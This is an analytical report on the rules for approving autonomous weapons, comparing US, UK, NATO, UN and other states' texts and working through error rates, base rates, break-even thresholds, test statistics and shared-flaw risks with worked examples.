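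Defense Daily reports that commanders used cut-off values in Iraq and Syria during the Obama administration, and that the Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. The public does not know what thresholds, if any, commanders use now. The instruction on approving sensitive targets is classified, according to the U.S. Air Force.

The estimate can be rough even for ordinary weapons. When time is short, forward observers or aircrew may make the estimate and report it by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method that can increase risk. More careful estimates still leave out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions and people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and drivers passing the target.

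The method assumes that the target has been correctly identified, so it measures the danger to people around that target but not the chance of attacking the wrong one. This is its most serious weakness for autonomous weapons. The Joint Chiefs note in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. A munition that picked the wrong transmitter one time in twenty could still get a low estimate over a thinly populated area, and a fairly junior commander could then have the power to launch it. To avoid this, a commander would need a second threshold based on both the weapon's rate of wrong identifications and the people nearby.

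The 2015 method compares the cut-off with the casualty estimate for a single engagement, which creates another difficulty when munitions are launched in a salvo. If a commander launches twenty munitions, each with an estimate of one casualty, every attack is below a cut-off of five, but the expected total is twenty. Who has to approve the launch could therefore depend on whether staff treat it as one decision or twenty.

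Some armed robots might not need a casualty estimate. The method does not require one for direct-fire ground weapons, such as machine guns and tank cannon, because the danger to bystanders comes mainly from where the rounds land and not from an explosion. Under the 2015 text, this exception would also cover an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. The law of war would still apply, but no casualty estimate would require the decision to go to a higher commander.

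The rules for moving targets offer a partial solution. An analyst may draw the danger zones around nearby buildings instead of around the target, and the estimate stays low if the target is outside all of them when the weapon hits. Planners could draw such zones around every home and clinic in the valley and program an autonomous munition not to strike inside them. That would help protect buildings if the map is right, but it would not protect people passing a target, such as a family driving past a radar.

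### Approving a mode before the attack begins

Air and missile defence has relied on approval in advance for decades, because an attack may leave no time to send a request up the chain of command. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers two kilometres in under seven seconds. A commander therefore approves an operating mode, and the system fires at whatever meets its criteria.

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless an operator stops it. A crew can use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and still decide for itself whether to fire on aircraft. This division is sensible because ballistic missiles leave less time to decide and have nobody on board. However, it requires the system to tell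 ballistic missiles from aircraft, which Patriot failed to do in 2003.

Aegis, the radar and missile system on many US Navy warships, allows finer choices. The crew can write rules that describe a threat by features such as speed, altitude, direction and identity. They can then decide whether the ship should fire automatically at anything that matches or wait for a person's approval. The captain might allow automatic fire at fast, low objects heading for the ship and require approval for everything else. With Phalanx, the captain mainly decides when the crew may leave it in automatic mode.

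Higher commanders limit these choices without taking part in each engagement. In American air defence, the officer responsible for a whole area sets a "weapons control status". Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under weapons free, a crew may shoot down an aircraft whose identification equipment has failed, because nobody knows what it is. Weapons tight protects such an aircraft, but it also gives an unidentified attacker a better chance of getting through.

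Air-defence units also use "autonomous" in a different sense. A battery enters "autonomous operation" when it loses contact with its headquarters, and its own commander then decides whether to fire, whatever mode the equipment is in. A report that a battery was operating autonomously might therefore mean only that it had lost contact with its headquarters.

Approval in advance is easier to defend for these systems than for a munition searching a valley, because the crew stays with the weapon, watches the airspace it covers, and can change the mode or stop firing when something looks wrong. A battery commander who launches a radar-hunting munition may get no further information from it.

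### What the commander has to predict

Someone who approves a weapon's mode, or the area and period in which it may operate, has to make predictions about objects that nobody has seen yet, unlike someone who approves a strike on one known radar.

| | One known radar | Automatic air defence | Radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the commander approves | One attack on that radar | Fire at anything that meets the criteria while the mode is on | An attack on any matching radar in one area during a set period |
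| Identity | Whether analysts have identified it correctly | Whether the system will distinguish attackers from friendly and civilian aircraft | Whether the munition will distinguish enemy radars from decoys and similar transmitters |
| Bystanders | Who will be near it at impact | What else will fly through, and where debris will fall | Who will be near any place where a match might appear |
| Change | Whether the radar will move or civilians will arrive before impact | When traffic or the threat will change enough to need another mode | Whether the area will change before the period ends |

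The length of an approval can matter as much as the quality of the weapon. A simple way to see this is to multiply the number of harmless objects the system will meet by the chance that it attacks any one of them:

expected wrong attacks = harmless objects per hour × hours × chance of attacking each one

Suppose an automatic air-defence system meets 40 friendly or civilian aircraft an hour and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing at each. Over six hours it meets 240 aircraft, and the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.024, or about a 2.4 per cent chance of one. If the crew leaves the system in that mode for 30 days, it meets 28,800 aircraft and the expected number rises to almost three, even though the chance of firing at each aircraft stays the same.

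These numbers are invented, and real errors would not be spread so evenly. Still, the arithmetic suggests that a commander should know how much civilian or friendly traffic to expect, and should approve a mode for no longer than that forecast is likely to hold. But short approvals may leave the defence off, or in a slower mode, when an attack arrives. The Department of Defense sets no maximum length for a commander's approval.

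Civilian flights follow schedules, so air traffic is easier to forecast than the presence of bystanders on the ground. An analyst watching one known radar can at least look for people before the strike, but a commander who has approved an area would need sensors over all of it to do the same.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the changes and described them in a June report, which NDTV republished. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon does not release it to the public.

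In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the military expects to move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". Such systems would go further, because a person who monitors a system might still be able to stop it.

In automatic air defence, the system already starts the engagement while a sailor or soldier supervises, roughly as the chapter describes. The new step would be to use this arrangement in joint targeting more generally, including for attacks that the US military has time to plan. The quoted passages do not specify which actions AI would initiate, and redirecting a surveillance drone needs a very different level of approval from launching a missile.

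The doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. An appendix says automation is no replacement for human thinking and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever tools they use. This rule is reasonable for assigning blame, but it does not specify how many AI-initiated attacks one person can monitor or when a commander should switch the system off.

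Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. However, the statement did not define "critical operational decisions". The phrase might cover only the decision to switch on an automatic mode, with no person approving the attacks that follow. Phalanx already selects and strikes targets, so the official's second claim can be true only if Phalanx's software does not count as AI.

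The new chapter probably gives no officer new authority to attack. In the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff described their doctrine as authoritative but let commanders depart from it in exceptional circumstances. The doctrine guides how commanders plan and choose targets, while their authority to engage comes from orders and the rules of engagement. If the 2026 edition works the same way, a commander who wants AI to initiate attacks will still need a weapon the department has approved for that use and a delegation that covers it.

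The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 is supposed to deal with part of this. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the June presidential memorandum requires the new version to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The Pentagon could meet that requirement by naming the lowest rank that may approve an autonomous mode, or by reserving some uses for a combatant commander. It could also repeat that commanders must follow their orders and keep setting the rank separately for each operation.

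## What other states and international texts require of those who approve

Most governments promise that people will stay responsible for autonomous weapons, and some promise to train those people, but few have published anything as specific as the American list of officials who must approve such a weapon. International texts are even less specific about who approves, though some give more detail on what that person should understand.

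### Britain's responsible officers

British policy dates from June 2022, when the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) was published. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2026 the ministry still used that phrase and said it had no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026).

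These two statements allow a good deal of autonomy. The ministry can say that people are involved in the use of the Royal Navy's Phalanx guns because a crew decides when and where the guns are active. Setting a munition's search area before launch could also count as involvement. The policy therefore rules out a weapon that nobody directs, but it does not specify who must approve an attack, or when.

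The ministry's principles require "relevant individuals" to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. It is hard to tell from this whether a brigade commander has to know a weapon's error rate.

The more detailed rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Each major defence organisation now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. There were 18 by September 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe them as "in the foothills" and still working out how to fit the new duties into existing reporting lines and where the resources would come from. Officials were still writing guidance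 on what evidence project teams should provide.

Naming an officer makes someone answerable if an organisation ignores the rules. But overseeing compliance across all of an organisation's work with AI is a different job from approving a particular weapon. The American system requires three senior people to consider the same weapon, whereas the British one spreads supervision across 18 organisations. An officer close to a project may know it better than an under secretary would, but may also find it harder to stop the project.

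In late May 2026, Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets.

According to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), Carns denied that this view conflicted with government policy and pointed to British missile systems that already find and attack targets with limited human intervention. The published wording gives Carns some support, because "context-appropriate human involvement" never required a person to choose every target. Ministers could therefore allow much more autonomy without rewording the policy, and outsiders may not be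 able to tell when the practice changes.

By early December the government had not announced a change. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on the use of force, and repeated the wording about context-appropriate involvement. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) urges the new government to add mandatory testing and to be more open about how it applies its rules. Such testing may soon be more urgent, because in August Britain gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its military AI.

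### NATO, France and Australia

NATO members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. They promised "clear human responsibility", testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so each government decides who is responsible.

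In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under certain conditions. Commanders would have to set limits on targets, area and time for each mission, and the people involved would need suitable training. The committee's advice does not set a rule about rank, but it places the decision with the military command for a mission rather than with an engineer or a ministry.

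France also joined the Netherlands, Norway and four other European states in a 2022 proposal to the UN expert group. They proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. A chain of command is a limited safeguard by itself, since almost every soldier belongs to one, and the protection depends on what someone in the chain has to check.

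Australia has argued that control comes from a series of steps, including design, legal review, training, targeting orders and use. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) likewise cover AI "at all stages of the technology lifecycle". This approach is attractive because no single official has to know everything, but each may assume someone else has checked a difficult question, such as whether a munition tested in a desert can recognise radars in a port.

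### The Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, deals more directly than any other international text with the officials who approve these weapons. It is not legally binding. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

The declaration says endorsing states should ensure that "senior officials effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI with serious consequences, including autonomous weapons. It does not define "senior" or require these officials to approve each weapon. A state could comply with a review like the American one or with an annual briefing to a general.

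The commitment on training is better because it covers "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities", which includes the commander who orders an attack as well as the operator who launches the munition. Both need to understand what the system can and cannot do well enough to judge whether to use it in the circumstances. Training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

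The declaration requires no examination, minimum qualification or report to other states that would show whether the training worked. An officer could take a one-day course and still be unable to explain how a 1 per cent error rate per object differs from a 1 per cent chance of a wrong strike during a mission.

### Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine

These four states have published little or nothing about which official or rank must approve an autonomous weapon. Their statements at the UN show which rules they would accept, and reports from wars give some idea of what their forces do, but neither is a substitute for seeing the orders.

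Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that human control is an important way to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The source is an automatic transcript of preparations for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Evidence of Russian practice is patchy. The Lancet drone reportedly has an advanced ability to find targets by itself, but in.gr notes that the human role in the final decision is unclear. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. War on the Rocks describes this as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine with no human involvement. Somebody presumably launched the drone or set its mode, but there is no public information on whether that person had permission to use it autonomously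 or knew how it chose targets.

China told the same September meeting that it supported continued development of rules for emerging technologies. But in a 2022 paper it had described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons narrowly, as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expected. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, a ban would cover almost no weapons that a military would want to buy. China did not say in either statement who in its military would approve weapons that fall outside this description.

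Israel has been more explicit about the role of a person, telling the expert group that existing law does not require a human determination for each use, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On this view, people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. A planner could then make the important choices well before an operator launches anything. Reports about Lavender describe a different arrangement, in which an Israeli system recommended people in Gaza as targets but did not carry out the attacks.

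Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a UN protocol in November 2026, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Its forces also use drones that can choose targets. According to in.gr, the Saker Scout recognises and attacks preset categories of military target. Semafor describes AI-guided drones that increasingly pick their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator.

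Jamming makes it less clear who has approved the attack. If a drone becomes autonomous when its link fails, the last person able to approve the attack is whoever launched the drone or enabled its autonomous mode. A careful army would order that person to treat every launch into heavy jamming as an approval of autonomous attack. Ukraine may have such an order, but none appears in the reports.

### The UN expert group's text

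The most detailed international wording comes from a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding.

The chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its main purpose, so it covers a missile with an autonomous mode even if the missile also has another mode. A weapon sent against a "specific group of targets" falls outside the definition, but only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen that group themselves, for example a particular formation. A UN transcript records the chair's view that a category of target does not count as such a group if the system decides which members to attack. This is very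 close to the American rule.

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows most clearly what the negotiators wanted from approving officials. States were to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They should put the weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control" in which a human assesses the legal obligations. The people responsible for using a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks it may make by itself.

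The same draft called for training and instructions for operators and "those in the responsible chain of command". Personnel should learn what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the circumstances where they expect to use them. Specifying the circumstances is valuable because a commander may know how a munition performs on average but not how it performs in fog or among civilian transmitters.

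Negotiators weakened parts of this before adopting the report. They changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", which some delegations considered important because it could imply that the control need not be human. The text still makes clear that people exercise the control, directly or indirectly. The reference to a responsible chain of command was still in the draft in the last days of the talks, when Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep it, and it is not among the deletions the organisation later listed.

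A smaller change affects what approving officials have to know. In December, states were to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". According to another UN transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, and had amended a paragraph on it to require only that the matter "can be understood". The chair's summary of the adopted report uses the same wording for a weapon's use and expected effects.

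The chair was right that no government can guarantee what an officer understands. But a state could satisfy the new wording with a clear test report that the commander never opens. A better compromise would have been to require states to check that commanders understand the report, for instance by asking them to predict how often a weapon will fail in conditions like those they face.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Of the four properties, reliability probably matters most to an approving official.

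### Whether a judgment before launch is enough

During the last week of talks, the chair proposed that people could control a weapon indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Pakistan's delegate objected that acting carefully is different from having the capacity to act. The delegate argued that a commander could meet the requirement by making an honest prediction before launch, even with no means of limiting what the weapon did next.

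Norway agreed that a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but not always, because the law requires attackers to keep taking care as circumstances change. It wanted people to still be able to act on their judgments while the weapon operates. Singapore objected that this might be impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody has time to intervene usefully. Norway replied that people must be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon when the law requires one, but that it was not asking for constant control.

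Norway's position seems the most sensible. Singapore's example is a strong argument against requiring a human decision during every engagement, but it does little to justify letting a munition circle for nine hours with no way to recall it. A school might open or refugees might arrive in that time, and a commander who learns of this should be able to intervene.

The ICRC's delegate similarly told the UN group that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC treated the limits on time, area and targets as a minimum, while Canada and Israel regarded them as measures to choose from according to the circumstances.

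Delegates also argued over a limit on the number of attacks, which the chair's proposal no longer listed separately. Norway called the limit a practical way to make a weapon's operators seek approval again. The limit would also reduce the damage from a fault in a shared target library. If a commander may launch only five munitions before reviewing the results, the fault can cause at most five wrong strikes before someone has a chance to notice.

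### The November conference and the case for binding rules

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. States agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but did not commit to negotiating a binding treaty. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains.

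More than 100 states wanted a treaty, LB.ua reports, but the convention works by consensus, so a few states could block one. Russia obstructed stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules. Britain, which had thought existing law was sufficient, joined the consensus on the new mandate.

Supporters of a treaty argue that national rules leave too much to each government. Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. In a working paper for the September talks, ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house used by soldiers is a military objective only while that use makes it one, and a munition may not detect that the soldiers have left.

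Opponents reply that the law of war already covers every weapon. Israel considers that law sufficient, and Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm by being more precise. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal duties, and it opposes using the group's work as a step towards a treaty. The United States prefers national guidelines. It also helped draft eleven principles that the group adopted in 2019, under which people cannot delegate responsibility for obeying the law to machines, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* notes.

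National rules can be more precise than a treaty that 128 states have to accept. The American directive, unlike the UN text, names the officials who must approve a weapon. But a preference for national rules is convincing only if states write and publish them, and Russia's position would not require it to do either. A treaty would give other governments a common standard to cite when a state falls short, though one that used the September wording would still let each state decide the approving officer's rank and the acceptable error rate.

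| State or text | Who must approve | What that person must know |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Three named officials before development and three before fielding; a commander with engagement authority for use | Test results and a completed legal review before fielding; no published error limit |
| United Kingdom | No rank in the general policy; senior officers oversee compliance with AI principles | "Relevant individuals" must have an appropriate understanding |
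| NATO principles | Each member state decides | Systems should be understandable and tested; no standard for the approving person |
| Political Declaration | Senior officials oversee serious uses; no rank | What the system can and cannot do, well enough to judge its use |
| UN experts' text, 2026 | People exercise control directly or indirectly; no rank | It must be possible to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
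| Russia | Each state should decide, according to its UN statement | No standard in that statement |
| China | No office or rank in its UN statements | No standard in those statements |
| Israel | People may exercise judgment before use; no rank in its UN statement | No separate standard beyond existing law |
| Ukraine | No published office or rank identified | No published standard identified |

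## How expected benefit is weighed against risk

An official who has a test report but no published error limit must still decide whether a weapon's mistakes are worth accepting. The standard method is to calculate each option's expected value, by multiplying the benefit or harm of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and then compare the options. The answer depends heavily on how common real targets are in the area the weapon will search, which the official cannot learn from a test report.

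### The same weapon in two places

A hypothetical munition searches for enemy military vehicles and attacks whatever it identifies as one. In trials, it detects 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly identifies 2 per cent of other vehicles as targets.

Suppose that over a campaign a stock of these munitions examines 10,000 vehicles on the roads around a town, and 1 per cent of them, or 100, are military. The munitions flag 95 of the military vehicles. They also flag 2 per cent of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, or 198. They attack all 293 flagged vehicles, of which only 95, or about 32 per cent, are military. Statisticians call this probability that a flagged vehicle is military the positive predictive value. The base rate is the share of military vehicles among all those examined, which here is 1 per cent.

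Now send the same munitions to a stretch of front that most civilians have fled, where 20 per cent of the 10,000 vehicles are military. They flag 1,900 of the 2,000 military vehicles and 160 of the 8,000 civilian ones, and the positive predictive value rises to about 92 per cent. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

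A munition's detection rate is the chance that it flags a vehicle that is a target. An approving official needs to know the chance that a flagged vehicle is a target, which can be much lower near a town, where more of the vehicles are civilian, even if the weapon is the same. If the detection rate is 95 per cent, anyone who confuses the two will think that 95 per cent of the attacks near the town hit the enemy.

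Over 30 days in Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew. That is about one wrong shot per 20,000 sorties, which would look excellent in a trial. But the panel estimated that the 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

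Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that planners expected the batteries to face heavy missile attacks, which would have made largely automatic operation more sensible. Instead, the batteries encountered many friendly aircraft.

### The break-even rule

Whether 32 per cent is too low depends on how bad a wrong attack is compared with how good a right one is. Let B be the benefit of attacking a real target, H the harm of attacking anything else, and p the probability that a flagged vehicle is a real target. If holding fire counts as zero, an attack has the expected value

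pB − (1 − p)H

This is above zero when pB is larger than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

p > H / (B + H)

If a wrong attack is four times as bad as a right one is good, at least 80 per cent of attacks must be right for the benefit to match the harm. The munition meets this threshold at the front, where 92 per cent of its attacks are right, but falls far short near the town. Counting each right attack as +1 and each wrong one as −4, the campaign at the front comes to 1,900 − 640 = +1,260, and the one near the town to 95 − 792 = −697.

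The rule depends only on the ratio of H to B. The table gives the threshold for several ratios, and the share of vehicles in the search area that would have to be military for this munition to reach it.

| Harm of a wrong attack compared with the benefit of a right one | Probability needed | Share of military vehicles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.1% |
| 4 times | 80% | 7.8% |
| 9 times | 90% | 15.9% |
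| 19 times | 95% | 28.6% |
| 99 times | 99% | 67.6% |

The last column is probably the most useful for a commander, who may have an intelligence estimate of the traffic but cannot observe p directly. It also shows how much depends on the ratio. At 20 per cent, the front is good enough if a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a right one is good, but not if it is nineteen times as bad.

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reach nearly the same inequality from the law of war. They propose that the value of the intended effect times its probability should exceed the value of the unintended harm times its probability. They split the probability of success into the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the strike destroys it, and how closely its destruction is tied to the intended military effect.

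That last link is easy to forget. If the enemy has so many spare vehicles that destroying one achieves only half of what the commander hoped, B halves and the threshold rises from 80 to about 89 per cent.

A commander can also improve the numbers by choosing when and where to use the weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a loitering munition that recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull suggests launching it at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. The distance takes most parked buses out of the search, so a larger share of what the munition flags will be military. A bus hit at night will probably be empty, which lowers H even if darkness does not reduce the error rate. This is good advice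 as long as the commander checks that buses in the area are likely to be empty at night, since people fleeing a battle may well travel by bus then.

### The cost of not firing

Setting the value of holding fire at zero assumes that nothing bad happens if a real target gets away. Suppose instead that a military vehicle the munition spares goes on to do harm C, for example by shelling friendly troops. Holding fire then has an expected value of −pC, because the harm follows only if the vehicle really was military. Attacking is better when

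p > H / (B + C + H)

If H is still four times B and C is three times B, the threshold for p falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Near the town, where p is 32 per cent, an attack would make sense only if C were more than about 7.3 times B.

In missile defence C can be enormous. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) recounts how a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile in February 1991. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. A missile-defence crew can therefore reasonably fire at a lower probability than would be reasonable for a munition used against trucks, which can often wait for a better look.

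The need to defend a base did not in itself justify the 2003 arrangements, because the alternative was a Patriot under closer human control. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. According to Brookings, the US Army later required crews to engage aircraft manually. That rule might not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the system had classified the first as an anti-radiation missile and the second as a ballistic missile. Crews still usually leave both kinds of missile to the automatic mode.

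Officials can easily count C twice. If the only benefit of destroying a rocket launcher is that it can no longer shell anyone, B already includes the lives saved, and adding them again as C makes the threshold look lower than it is. Hegseth's instruction to treat delay as an operational risk puts C into the decision, so officials have to estimate H as carefully as C.

They should also consider a third option, checking again with a second sensor. Suppose this sensor examines every vehicle flagged near the town, and confirms 90 per cent of the real targets but only 10 per cent of the civilian vehicles. About 86 military and 20 civilian vehicles remain flagged, and the positive predictive value rises from 32 to 81 per cent, just over the 80 per cent threshold. The improvement is this large only if the two sensors' mistakes are unrelated, and a second camera that mistakes the same buses for troop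 carriers as the first would add little.

### What a clean test record can prove

All these calculations depend on the false-alarm rate being 2 per cent, but an official knows only the results of a limited number of trials.

Suppose testers show the munition 300 civilian vehicles and it flags none of them. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If the rate is r, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is

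(1 − r)³⁰⁰

If a weapon's true failure rate were 1 per cent or higher, no more than about one in twenty series of 300 trials would be completed without a failure. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate limit, so 3,000 such trials would lower it to 0.1 per cent.

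At the 1 per cent limit, the munitions near the town would flag 99 civilian vehicles and 95 military ones. A weapon that made no mistakes in 300 trials could therefore be wrong in slightly more than half its attacks. To show with the same confidence that at least 80 per cent of the vehicles flagged near the town would be military, testers would need to establish a false-alarm rate below 0.24 per cent, which takes about 1,250 trials without a mistake.

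An unreliable weapon can pass a small test by chance. A munition that flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets has a 36 per cent chance of making no errors in 50 trials with such vehicles, but only about a 0.2 per cent chance in 300. A rule that required only a clean record would therefore reward programmes for testing less. Officials need to see the number of trials alongside the number of failures, with separate figures for targets and for other objects, because a thousand successful attacks on tanks don't show how often the weapon would mistake a bus for a target.

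Testers cannot afford thousands of live trials of a munition that destroys itself, so they will have to do much of the testing with recorded data and simulation. That is reasonable, but the statistical limit then describes how the munition performs in the simulator, and someone still has to show that the simulator resembles the battlefield.

### Field conditions and an enemy who adapts

The 1 per cent limit holds only if the trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will encounter in use. Three hundred vehicles filmed on one desert range in clear weather are closer to a few trials repeated many times than to 300 independent trials.

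An experimental Air Force targeting program performed far worse when conditions changed. It had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which was used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right only about 25 per cent of the time, Major General Daniel Simpson said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), but it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". An official who required 80 per cent confidence and trusted the program's own figure would have approved every attack, and about three in four would have been wrong.

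Target recognition has improved greatly since 2021, so the 25 per cent figure is not a guide to current systems. But an official can still learn very little about a new sensor or viewing angle from a limit based on old trials.

The failure at Dhahran came from how long the computer had been switched on, a condition that looked even more harmless. The Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. According to GAO, its computer lost a little precision when it converted the time on its internal clock, and the error grew with running time. After eight hours, the system searched for a Scud 55 metres from the right place. After 20 hours, the error was 137 metres and the system could no longer track the missile. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, and its error had reached 687 metres.

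Three-hour trials could have missed this error, however many were run. Two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, Israel sent the Army data that showed the error after eight hours, but officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for that long. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

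An enemy who learns when a weapon fails can create those conditions on purpose, which makes the sampling problem worse. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing (sending false data) and decoys among the causes of failure. If the enemy puts 100 dummy vehicles on the roads near the town and the munitions flag 95 of them, the positive predictive value drops from 32 to about 24 per cent. Hitting a dummy usually wastes a munition without killing anyone, so it should have a smaller H in the sum than hitting a family car. Tricks that lead a weapon to attack people would be far worse, and Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* warns that enemies could try to fool a targeting program with misleading data.

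Testers can try the decoys they have thought of, but the enemy will keep looking for others. A weapon may still do well against an enemy who has not prepared for it. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times in 2026 that autonomous targeting works for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". An approving official should probably treat the limit from trials as a best case and revise it as field results come in.

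That requires people to find out what each strike hit. The same article cites a Politico report that Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent and reduced the team that assesses civilian casualties in the Middle East command from ten people to one. With so few investigators, the military may be slow to notice that a weapon's error rate in the field is higher than the rate in its test report.

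### One fault in a hundred weapons

Expected value also does not distinguish scattered failures from simultaneous ones. Suppose a commander launches 100 of the invented munitions, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a failure that makes it attack friendly troops. The expected number of failures is one. Now suppose that all 100 run the same software, with a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in it makes every munition fail on the same night. The expected number of failures is still one.

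| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more failures | about 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |

The munitions with the shared flaw would look better on almost every night. A unit could use them for weeks, see no failures, and conclude they were safer.

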